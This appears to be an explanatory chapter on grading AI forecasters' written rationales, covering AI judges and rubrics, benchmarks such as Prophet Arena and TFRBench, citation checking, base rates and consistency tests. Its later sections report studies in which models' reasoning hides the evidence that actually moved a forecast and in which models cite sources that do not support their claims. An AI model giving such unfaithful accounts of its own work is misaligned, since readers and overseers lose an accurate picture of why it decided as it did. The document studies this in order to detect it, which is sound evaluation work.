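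## Can AI judges grade explanations reliably?

An AI judge is a language model that grades text against a written set of criteria, called a rubric. A developer typically gives it the forecast question, the rationale and the rubric, and it returns a grade for each criterion, often from 1 to 5. For the Norland forecast, one criterion might be whether the base rate covers the same period as the question. The rubric would describe what earns a 1, such as a base rate for the wrong period, and what earns a 5.

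The developer also decides what information the judge gets. Without the cited sources, a judge may notice that a base rate covers a year instead of three months, but it can't check whether the committee majority is real. It needs the probability to grade coherence, but the probability may influence its other grades. If it sees the outcome, its grades may be biased by it, as people's are.

Researchers can test an AI judge in three ways. They can compare its grades with human grades, check whether higher grades go with more accurate forecasts, or plant errors in sound explanations and count how many it detects. A judge that does well on one test can still fail another. For example, a judge that gave long rationales higher grades, as the tournament raters did, would agree well with those raters but predict accuracy poorly.

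### Prophet Arena's five grades

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2025, scores models' forecasts and separately grades their reasoning. Each model first explains its reasoning in response to a prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then grades the explanation on five dimensions. Its instructions show how to use the scale with an example that a human expert graded.

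The table gives average grades for three of the 11 models, with GPT-5 in its high-reasoning version.

| Dimension | What the judge grades | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Choice and use of reliable sources | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.97 |
| Evidence extraction | Finding and interpreting relevant evidence | 3.66 | 3.47 | 2.88 |
| Synthesis | Combining and weighing the evidence | 4.14 | 2.93 | 2.29 |
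| Fit between reasoning and prediction | Turning the argument into a probability | 3.97 | 3.39 | 2.37 |
| Recognition of uncertainty | Allowing for doubts and counterarguments | 3.94 | 3.75 | 2.87 |
| **Average** | | **3.88** | **3.41** | **2.68** |

OpenAI's o3 came second with an average of 3.81, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the medium-reasoning version of GPT-5, both at 3.73. The models differed most in synthesis and in how well their reasoning fit their predictions. GPT-5's grade for source selection was 3.69 at every reasoning level, but its grade for synthesis fell from 4.14 at the highest level to 3.26 at the lowest.

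Models with higher grades tended to forecast better. Ranking the 11 models by average grade and by Brier score gives a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. General ability may explain much of this, since a more capable model may both forecast better and write better explanations. Three of the 11 are versions of GPT-5, and their Brier scores were almost the same (0.184 to 0.188) even though their grades for synthesis differed. Yang and colleagues don't report whether a model's better-graded forecasts were more accurate than its others.

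### Why similar grades can hide disagreement

To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had people grade 170 randomly chosen predictions with the same rubric. The raters could not see which model had written each text or how the judge had graded it. The average absolute difference between their grades and the judge's was 0.42 points, and over 94% were within one point.

Such figures can arise by chance when most grades are similar. Suppose people give 70% of rationales a 4 and the rest a 3, while a judge assigns 4s and 3s at random in the same proportions. One gives a 4 and the other a 3 in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, so the average difference is 0.42, the same as in the study, and every grade is within one point. The judge's average grade also matches the people's. A judge that gave every rationale a 4 would have an average difference of only 0.30.

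Kappa is 0 for both of these useless judges because it measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. The random judge agrees with people 58% of the time, the same rate that chance predicts. For the judge that always gives a 4, the observed and expected rates are both 70%.

Prophet Arena's real grades vary more than this, so its judge probably agrees with people more than chance would predict. But some of that agreement may come from distinguishing strong models from weak ones. To test whether the judge can also tell one model's good rationales from its bad ones, researchers would have to calculate kappa or a correlation separately for each model and compare it with the agreement between two people. Yang and colleagues report none of these figures for the human check.

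*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) uses a better method for this purpose. It calculates kappa by comparing, item by item, AI judges' yes-or-no verdicts on 60 forecast explanations with the majority vote of human evaluators. But 60 items give only a rough estimate. If a judge agreed with the human majority on 85% of them and 50% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.88.

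### What people prefer in a rationale

Agreement with people is a good standard only if people prefer rationales for good reasons. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) studied this using Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, two collections of paired AI answers in which people had picked the better one. The study used 1,367 questions on maths and logic from Chatbot Arena and 80 on general and mathematical reasoning from MT-Bench.

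Three AI models scored the answers on 12 attributes, and the three lead researchers scored a sample. Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict people's choices from these scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to its predictions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. Faithfulness ranked in the top five in only one of the eight analyses (four sets of scores for each of two collections).

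A rationale is plausible here if it sounds right, whether or not it is true. On a maths question, a reader can check the steps and reject a plausible mistake. She cannot check in the same way whether a committee majority justifies adding ten percentage points to a forecast, so plausibility may influence her more there. This is a guess, because the study included no forecasts. The researchers also did not measure how well their scores agreed with each other.

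An overall preference can also hide specific weaknesses. For example, GPT-4 was among the top three models overall, but on MT-Bench the older GPT-3.5 Turbo beat it at arithmetic and at avoiding contradictions. A developer who wants to improve a forecaster's explanations would learn more from separate grades for each quality.

### TFRBench and its reference explanations

Some judges compare each explanation with a model answer instead of relying on a rubric alone. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, took this approach to forecasts of time series, which are measurements repeated at regular intervals. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has ten datasets in five areas:

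- **Energy:** solar power and electricity use
- **Sales:** car parts and pasta
- **Computing:** the load on cloud storage and visits to Wikipedia pages
- **Transport:** motorway traffic and New York taxi trips
- **Finance:** Amazon and Apple share prices

These datasets don't come with explanations, so Ahamed and colleagues generated their own with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model:

1. The model searches the web for events in both the past period and the period to forecast.
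2. It writes down its assumptions, checks them by web search, and drafts several explanations.
3. In a separate step, it turns each explanation into a numerical forecast without seeing the actual later values.
4. A program measures each forecast's error against the actual values. The model, now acting as a verifier, grades how well the explanation and forecast fit together.
5. If no forecast is good enough, the model receives feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.

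An explanation qualifies as a reference if the verifier scores it at least 4 out of 5 and its forecast has a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) below 1. MASE divides the forecast's average error by the average error that a simple method made on past data. That method repeats the previous cycle, such as last week's values. The filter rejected 84% of the 103,660 explanations, leaving 5,379 forecasting tasks with a reference.

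Gemini 3 Pro then judges other models' explanations against the references. Testing a new model on every task costs about $45. The table shows the published grades, averaged over the ten datasets, for models that had to explain their forecasts but could not search the web.

| Model | Knowledge of the field | Trend and seasonal pattern | Relevant events | Fit between text and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
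| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.89 | 2.76 | 2.21 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 2.33 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.86 | 2.30 | 1.92 | 4.21 |

The Gemini models usually produced numbers that matched their text, but all three models did poorly on trends and events. Writing an explanation first did not always improve the forecast. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's MASE from 1.04 to 0.83 on solar power but raised it from 0.72 to 1.11 on Amazon's share price. Ahamed and colleagues attribute such failures to "narrative bias", in which a model's forecast follows a causal story it made up.

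### How the later values affect the grades

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference explanations without seeing the later values, but it had information about later events, and the later values determined which explanations became references. One reference for solar power in Alabama includes an instruction to cut forecast output to between 10% and 30% of normal on 7 and 8 April 2006 because of a tornado outbreak. A forecaster would not normally know those dates in advance. She might sensibly write that spring storms will cause a few sharp drops on unpredictable days, but her explanation would still fall short of the reference.

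Ahamed and colleagues included later events in the references, which might otherwise have described a sudden change as noise. To test whether this gave the references an unfair advantage, they told the other models about the later events on 100 tasks. The average grade rose only from 3.08 to 3.11, so not knowing about those events doesn't explain most of the low grades.

The judge's instructions create a larger problem because they contain the actual later values and present the reference as the ideal analysis. One criterion is whether the explanation identified the right trend, which the judge can check against what happened. Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher grades forecast more accurately, but such a correlation is partly built in when the judge knows the answers. These grades may help a developer find out why a past forecast failed, but they can't show whether a judge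 could pick the better forecast before the outcome is known.

The later values also affect the benchmark's main result. Ahamed and colleagues report that models beat the simple method on 40.2% of tasks when they forecast directly and on 56.6% with the generated explanations. The 56.6% equals the average share of tasks, across the ten datasets, for which the generation process found an explanation that passed its filter. That process tried more than ten explanations per task on average and used the later values to choose among them. The paper describes no such selection for the direct forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

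Extra attempts could also explain why success rose with more rounds of feedback. The process succeeded on 39.1% of solar power tasks with one round, 70.4% with three and 88.0% with six. Ahamed and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback corrects errors. But if each round had an independent 39.1% chance of success, the success rate would be 77% with three rounds (1 − 0.609³) and 95% with six. Some tasks are harder than others, so the real figures for repeated guessing would be lower. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the feedback helped.

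The human check has similar limits. Three experts graded 20 samples, and their grades had a correlation of 0.70 with the verifier's. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.87. The verifier is also a different grader from the judge. Its prompt includes the forecast's MASE and links high grades to low error. Ahamed and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 between the judge and a second AI judge, Claude 4.5.

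### Length, familiar style and wording

Two AI judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested whether irrelevant changes to an answer would alter judges' verdicts. Some changes to the answer's emotional tone swayed almost every judge, and others swayed almost none. Agreement between models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini's agreement on reasoning patterns, is therefore weaker evidence that their grades are reliable than agreement between independent graders.

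Recent studies disagree about whether AI judges still prefer longer text. *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench and found a negligible length bias of at most 0.010. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October, found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested. It also found that position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in a pair, had almost disappeared.

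The difference may come from the choice of judges and tests. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges usually chose the longer one, as they should. A developer can run the same two checks on forecast rationales. Adding a paragraph of general background to the Norland text should not raise its grade, but removing the base rate should lower it.

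A judge may also favour text that it or a related model wrote. Neither forecasting benchmark measured this directly, but their results show no obvious sign of strong favouritism. Prophet Arena's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked its own explanations eighth of 11, and its forecasts were seventh by Brier score. In TFRBench, Gemini 3 Pro gave its own explanations the highest average grade, but it graded Claude Sonnet 4.5 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the references.

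A direct test of whether AI judges favour their own model family would have a Claude judge and a Gemini judge grade both models' rationales. Suppose the Claude judge gives Claude's rationales 3.9 and Gemini's 3.5, while the Gemini judge gives Claude's 3.6 and Gemini's 3.7. Claude leads by 0.4 with the first judge and trails by 0.1 with the second. That half-point difference suggests at least one judge favours its own family, but showing which would require human grades.

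How a developer uses a judge can also change its verdicts. *Judging the Judges* found that swapping the order of the two answers, a common safeguard, made three judges 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points less accurate on deliberately misleading pairs.

That result concerns the order of the answers. A developer can also test the effect of a rubric's wording by rewriting the criteria and grading the same texts again. For example, "supports its claims with evidence" might be reworded as "gives a source for every factual claim." The Norland rationale could earn a 4 under the first wording for its inflation figure and base rate, but it should lose marks under the second for the committee claim. If small changes like this alter which rationales score highest, the grades depend too much on the wording to be trusted.

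### Testing a judge with planted errors

None of the judges has convincingly met all three standards. The Explanation Quality Markers come closest on accuracy, but for single forecasts their correlation with it is weak. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* tests agreement with people properly, though on few items. The graders in the two benchmarks compare as follows:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Prediction of accuracy | Detection of planted errors |
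|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena's judge | Similar grades, but no measure that allows for chance | Yes between models, unknown for single forecasts | No test reported |
| TFRBench's judge | Tested against another AI judge | No fair test, because it sees the later values | No test reported |
| TFRBench's verifier | Correlation of 0.70 on 20 samples | No fair test, because it sees the forecast's error | Rejected 94% of 50 altered texts |

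For the test in the last row, Ahamed and colleagues altered 50 reference explanations, for example by adding invented events or swapping in material from another field. The verifier's average grade fell from 4.22 to 1.34, so it can catch some serious faults, but some of these were easy to spot, such as an explanation of solar power that discusses the wrong field. The verifier had already passed the original explanations, so the test can't show how often it rejects sound ones.

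A more demanding test would use the kinds of mistakes that forecasters really make:

1. Experts choose 100 forecast rationales and check that every claim and step is sound.
2. They write a flawed copy of each, with one planted error and the same length and tone. In the Norland text, they might use a base rate for cuts within a year, or count a July meeting as falling before the June deadline.
3. They write a harmless copy of each, with one sentence reworded but its meaning unchanged.
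4. The judge grades all 300 texts separately and in random order, without seeing the outcomes.
5. The experts count how often the flawed copy gets a lower grade than the original on the relevant criterion, and how often the harmless copy does.

The harmless copies show whether the judge reacts to the error or only to changed wording. If the planted error is an invented fact, the judge also needs access to the sources. With 100 flawed copies, a detection rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 88%. The experts would need about 100 flawed copies per kind of error to measure each rate that precisely.

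Even a judge that does well on this test can raise many false alarms when few rationales are flawed. Suppose it detects 80% of flawed rationales and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 rationales are flawed, it flags 160 of those and 80 sound ones, so two thirds of its warnings are correct. If only 50 are flawed, it flags 40 of those and 95 sound ones, so only 30% of its warnings are correct. In that case, a person should check the flagged rationales before anyone rejects them.

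## How do evaluators find claims that sound plausible but lack support?

Evaluators split the rationale into individual claims and look up the evidence for each one. They also test whether the argument leads to the stated number and search for evidence the forecaster left out, because a rationale can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

### Splitting a rationale into claims

The Norland rationale has five sentences but contains more than five claims. The first sentence contains four: the statistics office published a report on 31 March, the report put inflation at 2.3%, inflation had been higher before, and the bank's target is 2%. Three of these could be right and the fourth wrong, so an evaluator checks each separately.

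The evaluator finds the most important claims by asking how much the 70% forecast would change if each one were false.

| Claim | Type | Effect on the forecast if false |
|---|---|---|
| The report came out on 31 March | Sourced fact | None, if it came out a day earlier |
| Inflation was 2.3% | Sourced fact | At 2.7%, the 20 earlier cases would no longer be comparable |
| The bank cut within three months in 12 of 20 cases | Base rate | The starting point of 60% would change |
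| Falling inflation raises the real cost of borrowing, which gives the bank a reason to cut | Causal step | Small, because the base rate already reflects it |
| Most committee members favour a cut | Fact without a source | The forecast would fall to about 60% |
| A cut is likelier than the past record implies | Judgement | None by itself, since it rests on the committee claim |

The rationale also depends on an unstated assumption that the committee meets before 30 June. Evaluators should add such assumptions to the list, because a forecast can be wrong if even one of them is false.

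The labels matter because different kinds of claims need different evidence. "I add ten points" is a judgement with no source to link to, so the evaluator checks whether the forecaster gives a good reason for it. The committee claim needs a source because it is a factual claim about what particular people think, even though it may read like a judgement.

The percentage of supported claims can mislead. A rationale with good sources for nine of its ten claims scores 90%, even if the whole forecast depends on the tenth.

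### Checking each source

A link in a rationale may lead to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems had cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and the study counted dead addresses without a copy as invented. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not work and 3–13% had apparently never existed.

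The researchers call the second range a lower bound, but their method can overcount, since the archive may never have saved some real pages. The ten systems also date from 2025 or earlier. Dead links are now easy to reduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cut them to below 1% when they could run the same check on their own answers.

The source also has to predate the forecast. This matters most when developers test a system on past questions, because an article from July could reveal what the bank did in June. The date printed on a page is not reliable enough to rule this out. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used 17.4 million news articles with stated dates from 1995 to 2029, so they relied on the time when an archive collected each article. A page can also change after publication, so Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate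 Forecasts*, limited their forecaster's searches to pages that the search service listed as both published and last updated before the question's date.

Several cited sources may all draw on the same original source. Suppose the Norland forecaster supports the committee claim with links to three newspaper articles that all quote the same interview with one committee member. The evaluator should count them as a single source, and a weak one, since it is one member's impression of her colleagues. To discover this, the evaluator has to trace each article's information back to its origin.

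AI forecasters may not weigh the credibility of sources themselves. Lu and Zhang found that the same articles moved the forecasts of systems built on small language models by about 21 percentage points, whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

### How often do cited sources support the claims?

A claim can cite a real, relevant page that doesn't support it. *ReportBench*, a 2025 test of AI research agents, distinguishes "citation hallucinations", which are invented references, from "statement hallucinations", which are statements that depart from their real sources. Statement hallucinations are harder to notice because the link works.

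It is also much more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions in reports with links. A program split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citation. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. An AI judge then compared each sentence with the cited page.

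For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of supported claims, at 77%, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48%.

The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, so the claims that failed were not necessarily false. Because of the rule for passages, the judge may also have checked some pages against sentences they were never meant to support.

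As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were relevant at every limit. Many AI forecasters also run dozens of searches, so their rationales may have the same weakness.

Dividing the work among several models creates another place for errors. One model may read the sources and write notes, and another may write the report from those notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs human checkers to compare each sentence with the system's plan, its research notes and its list of verified links. A sentence can match the notes even when the notes misstate the source, so a complete check must also compare the sentence with the original page.

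Evaluators can also miss unsupported claims if they look only at the average score. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim's support from 0 to 2, and reports both the average and the share of claims with full support. If half the claims score 2 and half score 0, the average is 1, the same as if every claim had partial support, but the share with full support is 50% rather than 0%.

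### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Most of these figures depend on an AI judge, whose mistakes can change the results considerably. Onweller and colleagues calibrated theirs by manually reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts. Even if the reviewers had agreed with 90 of 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 83% to 94%.

An evaluator can correct for a judge's mistakes by having people recheck a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 48% of claims. People recheck 100 accepted claims and find support for 95. They also recheck 100 rejected claims and find support for 30, perhaps because the judge missed a table deep in a long document. The corrected share of claims with support is 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.30, or about 61%.

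Evaluators should check claims from many rationales. They learn more about a system from 200 claims drawn from 200 rationales than from 200 drawn from ten, because a misreading of one report may lead to the same mistake in every sentence of a rationale.

Evaluators need to look up the facts, because asking a model whether a text seems true is unreliable. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models whether news passages were fabricated. The models flagged the fabrications but also nearly half of the genuine news.

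### Unsupported claims in forecasts

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) come close to measuring factual errors in forecast rationales. They gave four advanced models 1,300 Polymarket questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024, and asked them to recall what happened. An answer with the wrong outcome scored 0. If the outcome was right, another model searched the web to check the facts in the explanation. The answer scored 0.5 if the checking model found clear errors and 1 if it didn't.

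Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and subject. Those averages mix wrong outcomes with wrong facts, so they don't show the share of explanations that contained errors. The models were also recalling past events, whereas a rationale for a real forecast supports a prediction about an event that hasn't happened.

The checker was also lenient. Bhaskara and colleagues instructed it to accept a claim when in doubt, and to flag a date only if it was wrong by months or years. Their paper opens with a model that placed the 2024 Emmy Awards on 22 September instead of 15 September, an error that their own checker should let pass under these instructions.

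The models forecast worse on questions that resembled past events whose outcomes they had recalled confidently but incorrectly. Their forecasts were no worse when they had recalled the outcome correctly but got some details wrong than when they had recalled everything correctly. Some factual errors may therefore do little harm to a forecast, which agrees with what Chai and colleagues found in agents' research sessions.

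*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that in ordinary question answering, answers were correct less often when the reasoning contained invented facts. On one set of factual questions, 41% of answers were correct when the reasoning contained no invented facts, compared with 26% when it contained at least one. On another set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions may lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, so these gaps alone don't show that the invented facts caused the mistakes.

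### Recomputing the base rate

A base rate can be arithmetically correct but depend on a questionable choice of past cases. The Norland forecaster counted every case where inflation came within half a point of the target. That includes cases where inflation was rising towards the target from below, which an evaluator could reasonably leave out because the bank had less reason to cut rates. If the bank began making decisions by committee in 2012, she could also leave out everything before then.

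To see how much the choice matters, she has to carry each base rate through to the final forecast. It is easiest to do this with odds. A probability of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5, and 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The committee claim therefore multiplied the odds by 2.33/1.5, or about 1.56. Applying the same multiplier to other base rates gives:

| Earlier cases | Cases with a cut | Base rate | Forecast |
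|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 20 | 60% | 70% |
| Inflation falling towards the target | 11 of 14 | 79% | 85% |
| Since 2012 | 4 of 9 | 44% | 55% |
| Falling, and since 2012 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 67% |

The forecast ranges from 55% to 85% depending on which cases are used, so the choice of cases affects it more than the unsupported committee claim does. Readers can't see this from a rationale that gives only "12 of 20".

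Recomputing the base rate can't show which set of cases is right. The strictest set seems the most relevant, but it has only seven cases, and one more cut would raise its base rate from 57% to 71%. Even with all 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 39% to 78%. The evaluator should decide which cases belong in each set before she counts the cuts, or she may choose the set that agrees with her own forecast.

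### Testing the argument

Even if every claim has a good source, the argument may not support the stated number. Evaluators can test this with the comparison described earlier, in which readers who can't see the number infer it from the text.

Suppose ten people read the Norland rationale without seeing its 70% forecast. Their guesses at the forecast average 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the average is 12/√10, or about 4 points, so the 15-point gap between their average and the stated forecast is probably not due to the choice of readers.

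Some readers will guess the chance of a rate cut without using the text, so another ten readers should see only the question. If their estimates also average 55%, the first group may have learned nothing from the text. The test can't show whether the claims are true.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts using its probabilities and written reasoning on several related questions. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the written reasoning. The text therefore contained useful information that the probabilities did not, although some of the benefit may have come from facts GPT-5.1 had found on the web rather than from its arguments.

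Evaluators can also ask the same system to justify the opposite forecast. If its real forecast is 70%, the system writes one rationale for 70% and another for 30%. Graders see both without the numbers and guess which belongs to the real forecast. If they are right only half the time, the system can argue equally well for either side, and a persuasive rationale is no reason to believe the forecast. An evaluator needs about 85 pairs of rationales, each on a different question, to reliably distinguish graders who are right 65% of the time from graders who are guessing.

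Graders might pass this test just by knowing which outcome is more likely, so the evaluator should also record guesses they make without the texts. If they fail, the original rationale isn't necessarily bad, since there may be good arguments on both sides when the true chance is close to 50%. The test is more informative for a forecast of 95%, where the case for the other side should be visibly weaker. Checking the claims in both texts also helps, because the system may have had to invent facts to argue for 30%.

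*Martingale Score* (2025) uses questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to test for a related fault, reasoning that merely strengthens a model's initial opinion. Before seeing new evidence, a rational forecaster can't expect it to move her forecast in a particular direction. If she could, she should have changed the forecast already. So if forecasts that start at 70% usually rise after a model reasons, and those that start at 30% usually fall, the reasoning is probably just reinforcing the first guess.

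An evaluator can also change one premise in the text and ask new readers to infer the forecast. She should write down beforehand how much she expects their average guess to change. If "most members favour a cut" becomes "most members oppose a cut", the guess should fall sharply. If she deletes the sentence about the cost of borrowing, it should hardly change. If changing a supposedly important premise makes no difference, the argument doesn't depend on it.

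This test shows only what the written argument depends on. To learn what the system depended on when it produced the 70%, evaluators have to change the evidence in its input.

### Asking related questions

An evaluator can check whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are logically consistent without knowing the outcome. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut by 30 June, the chance of no cut by then must be 30%. The chance of a cut by 30 September must be at least 70%, because that includes every cut by 30 June. The chance of a cut of at least half a point by 30 June can't be higher than 70%.

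Language models from 2024 often failed checks of whether their probabilities for related claims were consistent. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote opposite, narrower and broader versions of uncertain claims, mostly about science and history. They asked GPT-4o about 100 of the claims. In 46% of cases, its probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to less than 85% or more than 115%. It gave the narrower version a lower probability only 66% of the time, though ties also counted as failures.

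*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such checks to forecast questions. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from forecasting sites. A failure was an error at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Newer models do much better when they have the same information each time. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on invented problems and found that they nearly always passed simple checks on opposites. In a harder task, a model might see a news source's track record and judge whether its latest report is true. If the source is 80% likely to be careful, and the report is 90% likely to be true from a careful source and 40% from a careless one, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation.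 On average, the overall chance that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave directly was within 2 percentage points of the one calculated from their other answers. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger gaps.

Consistency seems harder to achieve in real forecasting. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it separately about events and their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 22 points, as if it had given a cut 70% and no cut 52%. GPT-5.1 is older than Potash's best two models, and it searched again for each question, so it may have found different evidence. Some of the inconsistency was random, since averaging ten runs reduced it by about 42%.

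How the evaluator asks the questions also affects the result. Yang and colleagues asked for all the possible outcomes of an event in one answer, and most models did very well on consistency. This shows that models can make a list of numbers add up, but not that they would give the same numbers in separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked about share prices in separate conversations and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers ten times as inconsistent.

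Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But the correlation depends on which consistency check is used. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on a check of conditional probabilities correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

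A forecast can pass a consistency check and still be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A failed check shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Adjusting GPT-5.1's numbers until they agreed improved its Brier score by only 2.8%, far less than the improvement when Yuan and colleagues' model also read the reasoning.

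When a check fails, the rationale given with each number may be the most useful part for an evaluator. Suppose the rationale for a cut mentions the committee majority, while the rationale for no cut mentions that the bank's governor ruled out any change before the autumn. The system found both facts but left one out of each rationale.

### Looking for what the rationale leaves out

A rationale can be one-sided even if every fact in it is correct. Suppose the Norland forecaster finds a good source for the committee majority but omits the governor's statement, published on 28 March. Every claim would now pass a source check. If the statement should halve the odds of a cut, from 2.33 to 1.17, the forecast should be 54% instead of 70%.

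To find evidence that a rationale omits, an evaluator has to look beyond the rationale. Ideally, she searches before reading it, so that the forecaster's choice of topics doesn't steer her. Given the question and the forecast date, she lists the most important evidence on each side, then compares her list with the rationale. She should also read the cited documents in full. For example, central bank minutes that show a majority for a rate cut may also give the majority's reasons for waiting. She should finish before the question resolves, to avoid hindsight bias.

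A short rationale can't include everything, so an omission isn't always a mistake. The forecaster may have considered the governor's statement without writing it down. The evaluator should ask whether the evidence was available on the forecast date, whether a reasonable search would have found it, and how much it should have changed the forecast.

Two evaluators can estimate how much evidence they have both missed by comparing their lists, though no search can prove that nothing is missing. Suppose one finds eight important pieces of evidence and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's pieces. If she also found half of all the important evidence, the total is about 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that they searched independently and that every piece was equally easy to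 find. If both used the same search engine, their lists would overlap more, and the estimate would be too low.

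## Does the explanation describe what produced the number?

A rationale with good sources and sound logic can still be unfaithful, as when the Norland forecaster copies its 70% from a prediction market and never mentions it. An unfaithful rationale gives a reader the wrong idea of which news to watch and how much it should matter. Suppose that in May two committee members change their minds and the majority for a cut disappears. A reader who believed the rationale would expect the forecast to fall to about 60%, the base rate. But the system will report the new market price, which could be 68% if traders had never counted on the majority, or 45% if they had also noticed something else that made a cut less likely.

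*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people tend to group as faithfulness. Logical faithfulness concerns whether the stated premises lead to the answer, which is close to what a grader checks under validity. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether a model keeps writing after its answer is already recoverable. Causal faithfulness concerns whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation. A reader who wants to predict the next forecast needs something close to the causal kind, but the temporal kind is much easier to measure.

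### Removing one article at a time

The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model (8 billion parameters) trained to forecast. They changed the evidence in its prompt and compared how much its number and its chain of thought changed.

The study's questions have short written answers. One question was where the first court hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence would take place. The model reads the question, usually with five news summaries, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. The "probability" in this study is therefore the model's confidence that its own answer is right, whereas a Norland forecast gives the chance of an event named in the question.

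For each of 354 questions, the researchers removed each article in turn from the prompt, ran the model three times without it, and compared the model's average confidence with its average over three runs on the full prompt. In 460 of the 1,303 comparisons, the average moved by more than five percentage points.

They then measured whether the reasoning had changed too. A model words its reasoning differently each time, even with the same prompt, so they first measured how similar the three original texts were to each other. Their similarity score averages two measures, one of shared words and one of matching character sequences. Suppose the original texts have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other, and the texts written without the article have an average similarity of 0.44 to the originals. The change is 0.06, so the new texts differ from the originals more than the originals differ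 from each other. If the second figure is 0.51, the change is −0.01, which counts as no change.

In 107 of the 460 comparisons, or 23%, the reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation. Across all 1,303 comparisons, changes in confidence and in wording had a rank correlation of only 0.22. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that articles often influence a forecast without the reasoning showing it.

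The 23% could be too high, because a model's confidence also varies from run to run. If its standard deviation is five points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1 points. Even if removing an article had no effect, the difference would exceed five points in about 22% of comparisons, or 287 of the 1,303. The wording score would be at or below zero in roughly half of those, which would produce about 143 apparent cases of hidden influence, more than the 107 in the study.

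The real variation may be smaller than in this example. The researchers planned to check whether the shifts in confidence exceeded this variation, but the paper reports no result. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 107 cases reflect an article's influence rather than chance.

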